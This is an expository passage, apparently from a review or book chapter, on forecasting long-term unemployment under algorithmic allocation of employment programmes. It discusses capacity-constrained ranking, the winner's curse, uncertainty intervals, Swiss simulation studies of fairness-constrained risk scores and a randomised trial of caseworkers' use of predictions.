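Every estimator requires the allocation model in numerical form. A simple cutoff assigns 1 to clients who score above it and 0 to those who score below. If there are places for 16% of clients, the analyst sets the cutoff at the score that 16% of past clients exceeded.

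This fails when many clients have the same score. In the example, all high-risk clients tie, so a lottery decides which 40% of them get a place. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (2026) also uses a lottery for any rule that selects too many people. The planner treats a random fraction of those selected, equal to the capacity divided by the share of the population that the rule selects.

With several programmes of different sizes, it is easier to simulate the queue. Zezulka and Genin do so in three steps:

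1. Sort the clients into a priority list. The Flemish-style list runs from the highest risk to the lowest. The Austrian-style list starts with clients between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, again in descending order, and puts everyone else behind them in random order.
2. Give the client at the top of the list a programme that still has places.
3. Continue down the list until the programmes are full. The remaining clients get no programme.

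The second step can use *random assignment*, in which the computer picks one of the open programmes at random, or *best-match assignment*, in which it picks the open programme with the lowest predicted risk of LTU for that client. Zezulka and Genin treat these as lower and upper bounds on what caseworkers would achieve by choosing the programmes themselves. However, random assignment is not a true lower bound, because caseworkers can do worse than chance if they favour programmes that don't work.

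A single run produces only decisions, so estimating probabilities requires repeating it with new lotteries and new samples of clients. The allocation model records how often each kind of client gets each programme across these runs.

If the forecaster expects caseworkers to follow the rule only part of the time, she can mix the new practice with the old:

P_post(d | a, x) = λ · P_rule(d | a, x) + (1 − λ) · P_pre(d | a, x).

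Here λ is the share of decisions that follow the rule. The forecast is linear in the allocation model, so halving λ halves the forecast gain.

Caseworkers may follow the rule more closely for some kinds of client than for others, so the analyst has to check that the number of places filled still matches the number available. Suppose caseworkers withdraw every place from low-risk clients, as the rule requires, but raise high-risk clients' chance of a place only to 25%. They fill 100 of the 160 places, and LTU falls only to 40.5%. An analyst who didn't notice the 60 empty places might blame the programme for the disappointing result.

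### When one client's place depends on everyone else's score

With a fixed cutoff, the planner can decide on each client separately. When the number of places is fixed instead, the planner has to coordinate the chances of getting a place across all kinds of people, as Sunada and Izumi (2025) point out in *Optimal treatment assignment rules under capacity constraints*.

Suppose an office registers 25 clients and has four places each week. In an average week, ten of the clients are high-risk, and each of these has a 40% chance of getting a place. That chance rises to 67% in a week with six high-risk clients and falls to 29% in a week with 14. Over many weeks, about four in ten high-risk clients still get a place, so the forecast hardly changes. But in a small office, the results for any one month could be far from the forecast.

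The dependence also affects standard errors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) studies an Indian health programme for pregnant women and new mothers, in which health workers could phone only a limited number of participants each week. Ordinary significance tests assume that people's outcomes are independent, but if the programme ranks people and calls those at the top of the list, adding one person to the group can change who else gets a call, and therefore their outcomes.

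Boehmer and colleagues proved that suitably calculated confidence intervals are correct in large trials. They also found that the estimate is more precise when it compares only the people the policy selected with those it would have selected in the control group. Including everyone else adds only noise, and leaving them out usually shrank the intervals by more than half. The proofs cover randomised trials, so an analyst with old records can make the same comparison but has no proof that the intervals will be correct.

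Clients also arrive one at a time, so an office can't rank a whole year's intake before giving out the first place. One solution is to subtract a set number of points from the predicted benefit of each programme, with more subtracted for scarcer programmes. A client gets the programme with the highest result, provided it is above zero. If 8 points are subtracted for a course and no other programme has a result above zero for her, she gets a place only if the course is predicted to lower her risk by more than 8 points.

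The prices keep demand within capacity only if the predictions are good enough. Haghi, Salmani and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Through Dual Prices*, simulated 1,000 arrivals under such rules. In their ten-treatment data, a rule built from ordinary regressions sent 16% more people to the busiest treatment than it could take. The average wait was about 40 times the interval between arrivals, and it fell to about 20 times when they trained the predictions to account for the capacity limits.

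A forecast that ignores queues treats clients who are still waiting for a programme as if they had already received it. Haghi and colleagues assigned people who were never served the outcome they would have had without treatment, and subtracted a penalty for waiting. An employment service could do the same, since a course that begins in month ten has little time to prevent LTU.

### Ranking by risk or by benefit

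The priority list need not follow risk at all. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, contrast two rules, which for a bad outcome such as LTU take this form:

- *By risk:* give a place if E[Y^none | x] > t.
- *By benefit:* give a place if E[Y^none | x] − E[Y^course | x] > t.

The risk rule depends only on how a client would fare without help, while the benefit rule depends on the difference that help would make. If there were places for everyone, the benefit rule would use a cutoff of t = 0 and include anyone the course helps on average. *Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule* (2025) describes how a shortage raises this cutoff above zero, so that the available places go to those who gain the most. For a single programme with limited places, no other rule based on the same features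 achieves a lower LTU rate than the benefit rule.

Instead of either quantity, many agencies predict E[Y | x] from outcomes under their old mix of decisions. Liu and colleagues warn that such scores become unreliable when the mix changes, as when an agency expands a pilot.

How much the choice matters depends on whether the clients at highest risk also benefit most. They do in the running example, but did not in an American programme that Liu and colleagues discuss. The programme ranked people by how long they were likely to claim unemployment benefits and required those at the top to attend employment services. Black and colleagues (2003) predicted claim length better than earlier models, but found that claim length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. A more accurate risk score would therefore not have directed the services to the people they helped most.

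There is still a serious case for ranking by risk. Many people think help should go first to those who are worst off, even if others would gain more. Ranking by benefit can also favour groups that are already better off. Using records from Cook County, Illinois, Liu and colleagues estimate that supervised release before trial improved court attendance more among white non-Hispanic defendants than among Black or white Hispanic defendants. Ranking by these estimates would give white non-Hispanic defendants priority.

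Risk is also much easier to estimate than benefit. In the 1,000 records, the estimated risk for high-risk clients without a place has a standard error of 2.6 points. The estimated benefit of a place for high-risk clients has a standard error of 8.3 points, because it also depends on the 40 participants. If the service drew another 1,000 clients, low-risk clients would have about a one in seven chance of appearing to benefit more than high-risk clients, and practically no chance of appearing to be at higher risk.

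This is less of a problem if the aim is only to choose a policy. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) finds that even very coarse estimates of benefit can lead to nearly optimal allocations. A ranking only has to put people on the right side of the cutoff, and mistakes about people close to it do little harm because their benefits are almost equal. A forecast also has to get the size of the benefit right, so a service may have enough data to choose a good rule but too little to predict how much it will help.

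Liu and colleagues argue that an agency should defend priority for high-risk people on moral grounds rather than assume that it is efficient. A rule that puts high-risk people first and a rule that aims for efficiency are both allocation models, so a service can use the estimators to forecast long-term unemployment under each. It can then see how much extra unemployment, if any, it would accept by putting the worst-off clients first.

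### Choosing and grading with the same estimates

Best-match assignment also tends to make the forecast too optimistic. Suppose there are six programmes, and each would lower every client's risk by exactly 5 points. The analyst's estimate for each client and programme has a random error, typically of about 4 points. If she gives each client the programme with the largest estimated benefit, she will tend to pick the one whose benefit she has overestimated most. The largest of six such errors averages about 5 points, so she will forecast a reduction of about 10 points when any assignment would achieve 5.

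This is the *winner's curse*. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 *Management Science* papers that used data to design a policy and estimate its gains. Of these, 53 relied on model predictions to estimate the gains, and 35 of those 53 used the same model to choose the policy. Zezulka and Genin appear to do much the same in their Swiss simulation. They estimate each client's risk under every programme, use the estimates to assign best matches, and then average the same estimates to obtain the LTU rate. Part of the advantage they report for best-match over random assignment may therefore be spurious.

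The remedy is to choose programmes using one set of records and grade those choices using another. An error that made a programme look good in the first set is then no more likely than any other error to recur in the second. The most thorough version uses four separate samples: one to fit the model that guides the choice, one to work out the policy, one to fit the model for grading, and one to grade the policy.

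Bastani and colleagues show that even four samples are not enough if the forecast is still calculated from a model's predictions. Suppose a course's benefit rises in proportion to its length, up to 99% of the maximum length, and then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line through the origin fits past courses very well, with a typical error below 6% of the best possible benefit. A policy based on that line would choose the maximum length, where the predicted benefit is almost the best possible but the true benefit is zero. Fitting the line to a second sample would produce the same forecast. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, but argue that such errors can go unnoticed in far more places when a model has many features.

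Evaluating the policy with actual outcomes avoids this problem. If the analyst knows the probability of each decision under the old policy and chose the new policy using separate records, reweighting and the doubly robust estimator are right on average, however inaccurate the outcome model is. An employment service has to estimate those probabilities, so this holds only to the extent that its propensity model is right and its records include all confounders.

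Researchers disagree about how much this problem matters in practice. Earlier studies had predicted that using computers to match refugees to places would raise employment by 22–75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated a refugee population in which no matching could beat random placement, applied one of the published methods, and still estimated a gain of about 60%. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by re-evaluating the original matching on real American records, in which 33.7% of refugees had found work.

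| Estimator | Gain in employment (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 13.2 | none given |
| Reweighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original gains. They suggest that their models pull predictions towards the average and so understate the differences between places. The estimates show no consistent inflation, and most of the paper's other variants give statistically significant gains. But the intervals in the table are too wide to rule out either no gain or one larger than the original claim. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report a gain of about 10% in a randomised trial in Switzerland (*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*), though the trial used different data and had tighter limits on placement.

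### Intervals around the forecast

For a policy fixed in advance, a standard confidence interval is easy to calculate. Each client contributes one term to the doubly robust average. The standard error is the standard deviation of these terms divided by √n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the forecast. To get an interval for the gain, the analyst subtracts each client's actual outcome from that client's term and applies the same calculation to the differences.

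The refugee study answers a narrower question. Its intervals take the refugees and their new placements as given, and allow only for chance in where the agency had originally sent them. The estimated variance is

(1/n²) Σ (1 − π_i) · ((Y_i − μ̂_i) / π_i)²,

where π_i is the old chance of the placement, and the sum covers people whose old and new placements coincide. Someone with a 1-in-200 chance of her placement has her prediction error multiplied by 200 and then squared, so a few people in small towns can dominate the result. An employment service that wants a forecast for next year's clients also has to allow for chance in who registers.

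Bansak and colleagues reduced the variance by pooling all the locations that had received less than 1% of refugees. A person matched to the pool is sent to one of its locations at random. With pooling, the doubly robust estimate of the gain was 14.6 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 27.7. An employment service could pool small courses in the same way, but the forecast would then apply only if the service also assigned clients within the pool at random.

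Taufiq reviews other recent methods that bound the whole distribution of outcomes under a new policy, including its median and worst cases, rather than only the average. These bounds remain valid in small samples. He also develops *conformal off-policy prediction*, which gives a range for one person's outcome under the new policy, adapted to that person's features. For LTU, the range would often contain both possible values and so give a caseworker no information. The method would be more useful for predicting how many months a client will spend out of work.

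An agency can also design a policy whose gain it will be able to confirm. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, look for policies that balance the expected gain against the gain divided by its standard error. Moving only halfway from past practice to the new ranking would halve both the gain and its standard error, leaving that ratio unchanged. The policies most likely to pass a significance test depart most from past practice where programmes differ most in their expected results and outcomes vary least, and stay close to it elsewhere. They also assign places by probabilities rather than by a strict cutoff.

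## A full forecast from Swiss unemployment records

Zezulka and Genin applied their theorem to people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They estimated what each programme does for each kind of client, fitted risk scores, simulated the queue for places and forecast long-term unemployment (LTU) for women and men.

### The people and the programmes

The dataset covers 100,120 people aged 24 to 55. Zezulka and Genin kept only the German-speaking cantons, because caseworkers in the three language regions assigned programmes differently. Some people recorded under "no programme" had found work before a caseworker could assign them to one, and counting them would make doing nothing look more effective than it was. Zezulka and Genin therefore gave everyone without a programme an estimated start date, as if they had joined one, and dropped the 5,076 people who were back in work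 by then. This left 64,296 people. They trained the models on half of this group and simulated the policies on the other half.

The twelve months of LTU are counted from the real or estimated start date, which can be up to six months after registration. The forecast therefore excludes people who find work quickly, which helps to explain an LTU rate as high as 41.4%. In the German records used by *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), only about 15% of spells last longer than a year. A service that ranks people on the day they register can't tell who will leave unemployment within weeks, so it would also rank people whom the simulation excludes.

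The table shows the first programme people joined within six months of registering. The last column gives the simple sampling error of each LTU rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), and is not from the paper.

| Programme | People | LTU rate | Estimated effect on LTU (points) | Sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47,631 | 41% | – | 0.2 |
| Job search | 11,610 | 43% | +3.4 | 0.5 |
| Language | 1,504 | 47% | −5.3 | 1.3 |
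| Personality | 1,177 | 37% | −1.8 | 1.4 |
| Computer | 905 | 28% | −11.4 | 1.5 |
| Vocational | 858 | 29% | −11.1 | 1.5 |
| Employment | 611 | 43% | +1.8 | 2.0 |

One programme is far larger than the rest and appears to do harm, while the two most effective are among the smallest. Zezulka and Genin estimated these effects by calculating a doubly robust score for each person under each programme. They then fitted a regression forest, a model that averages over people with similar features, to predict those scores.

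Adjusting for features matters most for language courses. People who took one had an LTU rate 6 points higher than people without a programme, yet the estimated effect is a reduction of 5 points. Two-thirds of those who took a course were non-citizens, who had much worse prospects to begin with. Because the adjustment is 11 points, the estimate depends heavily on unconfoundedness.

### Three scores and two lists

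Zezulka and Genin fitted three risk scores, all logistic regressions on features an office would know at registration, including gender and citizenship. The first had no fairness constraint. They pushed the second towards *statistical parity* (another name for demographic parity) and the third towards *equal opportunity*, which requires the score to flag the same share of women as of men among people who become long-term unemployed.

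None of the scores is very accurate. With a cutoff of 50%, the unconstrained score classifies 64.4% of people correctly, while predicting that nobody would become long-term unemployed would be correct for 58.6%. The score flags only 38% of those who did become long-term unemployed. It also flags a larger share of women than men, by 11.6 percentage points. The parity constraint, which is designed to reduce this difference, cuts it only to 4.1 points, while the equal-opportunity constraint cuts it to 1.9.

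The simulation then filled places from the Flemish-style and Austrian-style lists, with either best-match or random assignment. It used 8,363 places for 32,148 people, as in the records, and further runs used up to five times as many places. The table gives LTU in per cent, and the gender gap (women minus men) and citizenship gap (non-citizens minus citizens) in percentage points. The scores are unconstrained except where stated.

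| Policy | LTU | Gender gap | Citizenship gap | LTU, 5× places | Gender gap, 5× | Citizenship gap, 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in 2003 | 41.4 | 3.9 | 15.8 | – | – | – |
| Flemish, best match | 38.6 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 34.6 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Austrian, best match | 38.6 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 34.6 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Flemish, best match, equal-opportunity score | 38.6 | 4.1 | 9.7 | 34.5 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Flemish, random | 40.0 | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 9.0 |
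| Austrian, random | 40.2 | 3.7 | 11.7 | 38.3 | 2.4 | 9.5 |

(The paper's own table of fivefold results swaps the labels for citizens and non-citizens, so that citizens appear to have the higher rates.)

In these forecasts, the choice of programme for each client matters much more for overall LTU than the choice of list. The Austrian-style list is no more efficient than the Flemish-style list, although it was proposed for its efficiency, and it leaves slightly larger gaps. The Flemish-style list does most to close the gender gap among married non-citizens, who tend to have the worst outcomes. The Austrian-style list does a little better for groups with good prospects.

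The simulated Austrian policy is simpler than the one Austria planned. AMS would have used two models, classing people as low-risk if they had more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within seven months, and as high-risk if they had less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within two years. Everyone else would have been in the middle group, so its size would have depended on the labour market, whereas in the simulation it is always the middle 40% of a single score. The tie in LTU is therefore evidence against the general idea of putting middling risks first, but weaker evidence about the AMS plan.

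### Why fairer scores helped women less

Women in these records have a higher risk of LTU than men, and the unconstrained score reflects this. Ranking people from highest to lowest risk therefore puts more women near the top of the list, so more of them get places in the effective programmes before those fill up. The constraints make the distribution of women's scores more like men's, which underestimates women's risk. Women and men then get roughly equal numbers of places in the effective programmes and improve by similar amounts, so the gap stays about the same.

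Under the Flemish-style list with best matches, replacing the unconstrained score with the equal-opportunity score raises women's LTU rate from 40.4% to 40.9% and lowers men's from 37.2% to 36.8%. With five times the places, the same change raises women's rate from 35.1% to 36.2% and lowers men's from 34.2% to 33.2%.

In this simulation the constraint shifts LTU from men to women but hardly changes the overall rate, which is 38.6% with or without it. With five times as many places, the overall rate is 0.1 percentage points lower with the constraint. According to the paper's abstract, fair scores undermine efforts both to lower overall LTU and to close the gender gap, but the results support only the claim about the gender gap.

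The finding also depends on how the agency uses the score. If a high score meant exclusion, underestimating women's risk would protect them. *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) similarly found, using the records of more than 300,000 German job seekers, that the same models could have very different consequences for fairness depending on whether the policy helped people at very high, high or medium predicted risk. The models were accurate on average but considerably less so for vulnerable groups. The study audited the predictions and who would be selected, but did not forecast anyone's unemployment.

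Some agencies could not use the score that did best for women. The simulated "Flemish" score uses both gender and citizenship, but the actual Flemish model no longer includes sensitive attributes because of privacy rules.

### How precise the forecast is

Zezulka and Genin report standard errors of 0.03 to 0.06 points for the average effects, which are too small to reflect how uncertain the effects are. Only 858 people took vocational training, and the sampling error in their LTU rate alone is 1.5 points, about 25 times the reported figure. The reported errors look like the spread of the model's predictions across 32,148 people, divided by the square root of that number, which would ignore any error in the predictions themselves. The printed confidence intervals are even narrower, and both ends of the interval for vocational training are given as −11.12.

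With a more realistic error, the effect of vocational training is between −14 and −8 points, so the best courses still look very good. Job search still appears harmful. But the estimates for employment programmes and personality training are too uncertain to show whether either helps or harms. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in the individual effects, which is greater than the uncertainty in the averages.

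A second problem is the comparison with 2003. The status quo figures are recorded outcomes, but the policy figures are model predictions, so if the model predicts too much or too little LTU overall, the error counts as an effect of the policy. The citizenship results suggest that this matters, because the predicted fall in LTU seems too large for the programmes to produce. Under the Austrian-style list with random assignment, LTU among non-citizens falls from 51.5% to 47.6%, or by about 450 people. Job search raises LTU on average, and the other five programmes have only 2,495 places. Even if non-citizens got all of those places, each place would have to lower a person's risk by an average of 18 points, which is more than the average effect of any programme.

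Some non-citizens may make unusually large gains, including from job search. But a regression forest also pulls predictions towards the average, which would make non-citizens' prospects look better than they were even without a change in policy. To correct for this, researchers could run the caseworkers' actual allocation through the same model and compare the policies with the result. Until someone does, comparisons between two simulated policies are safer than comparisons of either with the status quo. The same problem weakens the finding that the equal-opportunity score would widen the gender gap from 3.9 points to 4.1, but not the finding that it leaves a larger gap than the unconstrained score.

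### Did the best matches get credit for lucky errors?

Best-match assignment gives an LTU rate about 1.5 points lower than random assignment, and 3.7 points lower when there are five times as many places. The winner's curse could account for part of this advantage. Splitting the data into two halves ensures that the final forest never trained on the people it makes predictions for, but it doesn't prevent the winner's curse. If the forest overestimates how much a computer course helps some kind of client, the same error will both assign those clients to the course and make their predicted outcomes look too good.

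The forecast gain is suspiciously large. Cutting the share of people who become long-term unemployed from 41.4% to 38.6% means about 900 fewer cases from 8,363 places, or nearly 11 per 100 places, on top of whatever the programmes already achieved. The vocational and computer courses prevent about that many per 100 places on average, but they have only a tenth of the places, while job search has 70%. Closing job search altogether would avoid about 200 cases, and the other 2,495 places would have to prevent 700 more than they do now. Gains of this size require very large differences in how people respond to programmes. The estimates do vary widely between people, but some of that variation is error.

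Zezulka and Genin could have run a better test with the doubly robust scores they had already calculated for everyone in the test half. These scores include people's actual outcomes, so averaging them over the assigned programmes, instead of averaging the forest's predictions, would use real outcomes to correct the forecast. But the correction would be noisy. If the simulated assignment is unrelated to the real one, only about six of the 423 test clients whom the simulation sends to vocational training will have taken it in 2003. By the same reasoning, the whole forecast would have a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. With an error of that size, an advantage of 1.5 points over random assignment might not be distinguishable from chance, and the tie between the two lists could hide a real difference of a point in either direction.

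### What five times the places would require

The fivefold scenarios give every programme five times as many places, for a total of 41,815 places for 32,148 people. Since there are enough places for everyone, position on the list now determines who gets the 4,345 places in vocational and computer courses, rather than who gets help at all. Most of the improvement comes from expanding these courses and the other small programmes.

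The forecast assumes that a vocational course works as well with five times as many trainees. For that to hold, the service would have to find teachers and workshops of the same quality, and employers would have to take on the extra graduates without turning away other applicants. The paper doesn't include costs, so it can't show whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

The policies also send different people to these courses than those who took them in 2003. That year, about a third of the people in vocational training were women, 30% were non-citizens, and participants had earned more than the average client. The estimates for the clients whom the Flemish-style list puts first therefore rest on a few hundred people at most, and those for non-citizen women probably rest on fewer than a hundred. The gender gap of 0.9 points is best read as what would happen if the small courses kept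 their effects at that scale and worked for these new participants.

### Putting the worst-off first by changing the objective

A fairness constraint on a score distorts the estimate of who is at risk. Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, leave the estimates alone and change what the allocation tries to achieve. They used the same Swiss data, with 62,475 people, four programmes and an outcome measured in months of employment. Their method chooses the allocation that maximises

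Σ μ^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε),

where μ is the number of months a person is predicted to work under the assigned option, and ε sets how much extra weight the worse-off get. (At ε = 1 the sum of log μ takes its place.) If ε is 0, every month counts equally. If ε is 1, an extra month for someone expected to work 5 months counts four times as much as one for someone expected to work 20.

| ε | Average gain (months) | Gain, worst-off quarter | Gain, best-off quarter |
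|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.91 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 2.27 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.48 | 0.03 |

The quarters are based on how much people would work without a programme. Favouring the worst-off reduces the overall gain only slightly here because they also appear to gain the most. In further simulations, Körtner and Bach found that the reduction is larger if the better-off gain more from programmes. The formula doesn't use group membership, but raising ε from 0 to 1 increases the gain from 1.09 to 1.47 months for foreigners who don't speak a Swiss national language natively, and reduces it from 0.84 to 0.64 months for everyone else. It hardly changes women's gain.

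These gains are relative to giving nobody a programme, so they don't show an improvement on what caseworkers did. Körtner and Bach also state that they use the same estimates to assign people and to evaluate the result. The average gain of 0.90 months again looks large. If each programme had its average effect on everyone, filling the three helpful programmes and leaving job search empty would add only about 0.15 months per person, so most of the gain comes from predicted differences between individuals.

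Both Swiss studies rely on the finding that the worst-off gain most. Körtner and Bach estimate that vocational training adds 6.4 months of work for the worst-off quarter and nothing for the best-off. This finding needs particular care because a shortage of data could produce part of the pattern. Suppose a course lowers everyone's LTU risk by 10 points, from 60% to 50% for high-risk clients and from 30% to 20% for an equal number of low-risk clients. If many people skipped the course and few took it, a model may estimate the 60% and 30% well but predict something close to the average of 35% for everyone who takes the course. The course then appears to lower risk by 25 points for high-risk clients and raise it by 5 points for low-risk clients, although both groups benefit equally.

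Language courses don't show the pattern, so it isn't inevitable. Zezulka and Genin's results contain a further puzzle. If each client in turn takes one of the places available in 2003, the Flemish-style list serves the top 26% by risk, and the Austrian-style list serves clients between roughly the 44th and 70th percentiles. If high-risk clients gained much more, the Flemish-style list should produce a clearly lower LTU rate, but the two lists produce the same rate under best-match assignment.

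### Later records and other countries

The estimates from 2003 may also be out of date. In Mascolo and colleagues' data on 147,558 people from 2014 and 2015, training courses, which include language and computer courses, reduced employment over the three years after the start by 2.0 months among citizens and permanent residents and by 0.9 months among temporary residents. Using the 2003 data, Körtner and Bach found that computer, language and vocational courses each added between 2.4 and 3.4 months over a similar period. The labour market changed over the decade between the two datasets, the course categories don't match exactly, and hidden confounding may affect either study. Still, a service that expanded its courses in 2014 because of the older estimates could have made unemployment worse.

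The most effective programme in the later data was a temporary wage subsidy, which tops up the pay of people who accept temporary jobs that pay less than their benefits. It added 0.74 months of employment in the third year for citizens and permanent residents. Short courses on topics such as job applications did harm, which agrees with the 2003 estimates for job search, including the negative average effect found by Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter.

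Mascolo and colleagues then tried to improve the allocation with *policy trees*, which use simple questions to sort clients into a few groups and give each group one programme. They tested the trees on people whose data had not been used to fit them. With programmes kept at their existing sizes, the trees did not improve on the caseworkers' allocation. Expanding the wage subsidy could raise employment in the third year by up to half a month.

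This result is much less hopeful than the 2.8-point fall in LTU forecast from the 2003 records. Policy trees are cruder than a separate choice for each client, so they may miss real gains. They are also less prone to the winner's curse, because an error about one client can't determine that client's programme. The two results are compatible if much of the forecast gain from best matching is spurious, or if the programmes of 2014 differed less in their effects.

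Other studies are more favourable. According to Mascolo and colleagues, Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2023) found that vocational training in Belgium had positive effects in the medium term, especially for recent immigrants with little command of the local language. Simple policy trees there produced better average outcomes than either the observed allocation or a random one. An earlier Swiss study by Lechner and Smith (2007) also found that statistical rules did better than caseworkers. Whether reallocation helps therefore varies, and each employment service has to estimate the effect for its own programmes. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) notes that Germany's employment offices still leave profiling to caseworkers. Forecasts there would therefore describe a policy that nobody has yet adopted.

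### Predictions that opponents can share

Zezulka and Genin return to the Swiss results in a later paper, *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, to argue that agencies should predict outcomes under each option they have. They imagine a dispute between *hawks*, who would withhold places from the highest-risk clients on grounds of efficiency, and *doves*, who would serve those clients first. An ordinary risk score can't settle the dispute, because it describes a client's risk only under the office's usual decisions. A high score doesn't show whether she will stay unemployed unless someone helps her or will stay unemployed whatever anyone does. Doves will tend to read it the first way and hawks the second.

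Some researchers would instead have the computer recommend whatever decision best serves a chosen goal. Zezulka and Genin object that this helps only people who already share the goal. In their example, two caseworkers disagree about whether to send a client, Wallace, on a course. Doris has a list of the hundred neediest clients, and Harry has a list of the hundred who would benefit most. Wallace is only on Doris's list. Neither list shows how much the course would help him. He might rank 101st by benefit and gain almost as much as the hundredth client, or he might gain nothing.

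If both caseworkers knew Wallace's chance of LTU with and without the course, each could judge the decision by their own aims and by the other's. Doris might see that even Harry should support sending Wallace on the course, or that she would have trouble defending that decision. Zezulka and Genin call such predictions *discourse-supportive*. As a policy-level example, they point to their own forecasts, in which serving the highest-risk clients first narrows the gender gap without raising overall LTU, so hawks and doves could accept the same policy for different reasons.

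They also consider *steering*, in which modellers adjust the predictions to produce good decisions. Suppose modellers want to narrow the gender gap and know that the caseworkers in one city give their places to clients at moderate risk. The modellers could label more women there as moderate risks. The caseworkers would eventually notice that the scores had shifted and second-guess them, and the modellers would lose their influence and the caseworkers' trust. An honest prediction of each outcome does not give caseworkers this reason for doubt.

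The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects that algorithms always embody values, so nobody should judge them by accuracy alone. This objection has some force, because someone has to choose which outcomes to predict. Forecasts of long-term unemployment are of little use to policymakers who care about cost or wages. An agency can partly meet the objection by forecasting several outcomes.

A more serious objection is that the predictions may not be good enough for this use. Grote and Buchholz (2024) argue that predicting outcomes under each option is so difficult that agencies should often prefer ordinary predictions. Zezulka and Genin reply that methods are improving, and cite case studies by Sharma and Wilder (2024) in which targeting by estimated effects usually worked better than targeting by a risk score. Zezulka and Genin also accept that the estimates rely on assumptions, such as unconfoundedness,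 that need to be defended case by case.

The Swiss study shows that this is a large concession. If Harry doubts that the course would help Wallace, Doris can offer an estimate, but Harry can reasonably reject it. It is based on 858 participants, few of whom resembled Wallace, and it assumes that the records include everything important that caseworkers acted on in 2003. Their agreement about the policy is fragile too. It depends on a tie between two lists, and the data are too imprecise to estimate the difference between them to within a point, so another estimate could end the agreement.

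Going back to ordinary risk scores would not help, because anyone who uses them to allocate places still has to make unstated guesses about the same effects. The objection does limit what an agency should present as common ground. An agency can defend average effects for large programmes and broad groups, with realistic uncertainty intervals, much more easily than a prediction for Wallace. If the two sides still disagree about those averages, forecasting each option would at least show which effect is in dispute, such as what a vocational course does for high-risk women, and a trial could measure it.

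## Randomised trials of how staff respond to scores

Old records can supply every part of the forecast except the allocation model, which a trial can measure directly. The service randomly chooses which caseworkers see the score, or which clients they see it for, and compares the decisions in the two groups. The decisions made with the score give an estimate of P_post(D | A, X), and those made without it give an estimate of P_pre(D | A, X). Unlike a study of intended decisions, a trial shows what staff do when they are allocating real places.

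A trial also needs far fewer people to measure decisions than outcomes. In the running example, the new ranking raises the share of high-risk clients with a place from 10% to 40%, but lowers overall LTU by only 1.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a trial would need about 26,000 clients in each group and at least a year of follow-up. To detect a change in decisions, it would need about 100 high-risk clients in each group, even if caseworkers gave places to only 25% of those ranked high-risk under the new scores. It would need more if each caseworker treats her clients alike. The service could then combine the measured decisions with the outcome rates in its old records.

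### Swiss caseworkers and the predictions they ignored

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a trial in 21 Swiss employment offices from mid-2005 to the end of that year. A computer system predicted how many months of stable employment each client would have over the next twelve months under each type of programme, and with no programme for now. The researchers had fitted it to the records of 460,442 people. For one client, a caseworker might see 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job search or personality course. The screen marked the statistically best options in green, here no programme and the computer course, and the worst in red. The system's recommendations were therefore much like the best-match assignment that Zezulka and Genin later simulated, but the caseworker made the choice.

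The researchers gave a random half of the regular caseworkers in each office access to the predictions, so 146 had access and 137 did not. They randomised caseworkers instead of clients because a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients might apply what she learned to the others. Those with access had a one-hour introduction and were free to ignore the system. They were probably more open to it than average, since the researchers had left out anyone who refused in advance to take part. The two groups served 18,713 and 16,677 clients.

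Behncke and colleagues checked whether the first programme a client got within 90 days was the one with the highest prediction, counting no programme as a choice. They also computed predictions for the control group's clients, without showing them to anyone, to find out how often caseworkers would make the recommended choice anyway. In both groups, caseworkers made the recommended choice for 12% of clients and chose one of the green options for 29%. These figures exclude Geneva, where the two groups were not comparable and caseworkers hardly ever opened the predictions.

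In the mixture of new and old practice described earlier, caseworkers follow the system's recommendation in a share λ of decisions and otherwise decide as before, so their choices match the recommendation in λ + (1 − λ) × 12% of cases. Following the system in one decision in twenty would have raised the match rate from 12% to 16.4%. With over 30,000 clients in the comparison, chance is unlikely to have hidden a rise of that size, so the best estimate of λ is zero.

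Part of the reason is that caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37% of the clients in their group, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. The predictions might still have mattered for the clients whose caseworkers looked. Comparing those clients with the rest would be misleading, because caseworkers chose whose predictions to open. The researchers instead used an *instrumental variables* estimate, which in its simplest form is

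effect of opening = (match rate with access − match rate without) / share of clients whose predictions caseworkers opened.

If access makes no difference unless the caseworker opens the predictions, a one-point difference between the groups would mean an effect of 2.7 points on the clients whose predictions were opened. The estimated effect was zero for clients who had registered before the trial and between −2 and −3 points for those who registered during it, and neither differed significantly from zero. There was no clear effect on employment either.

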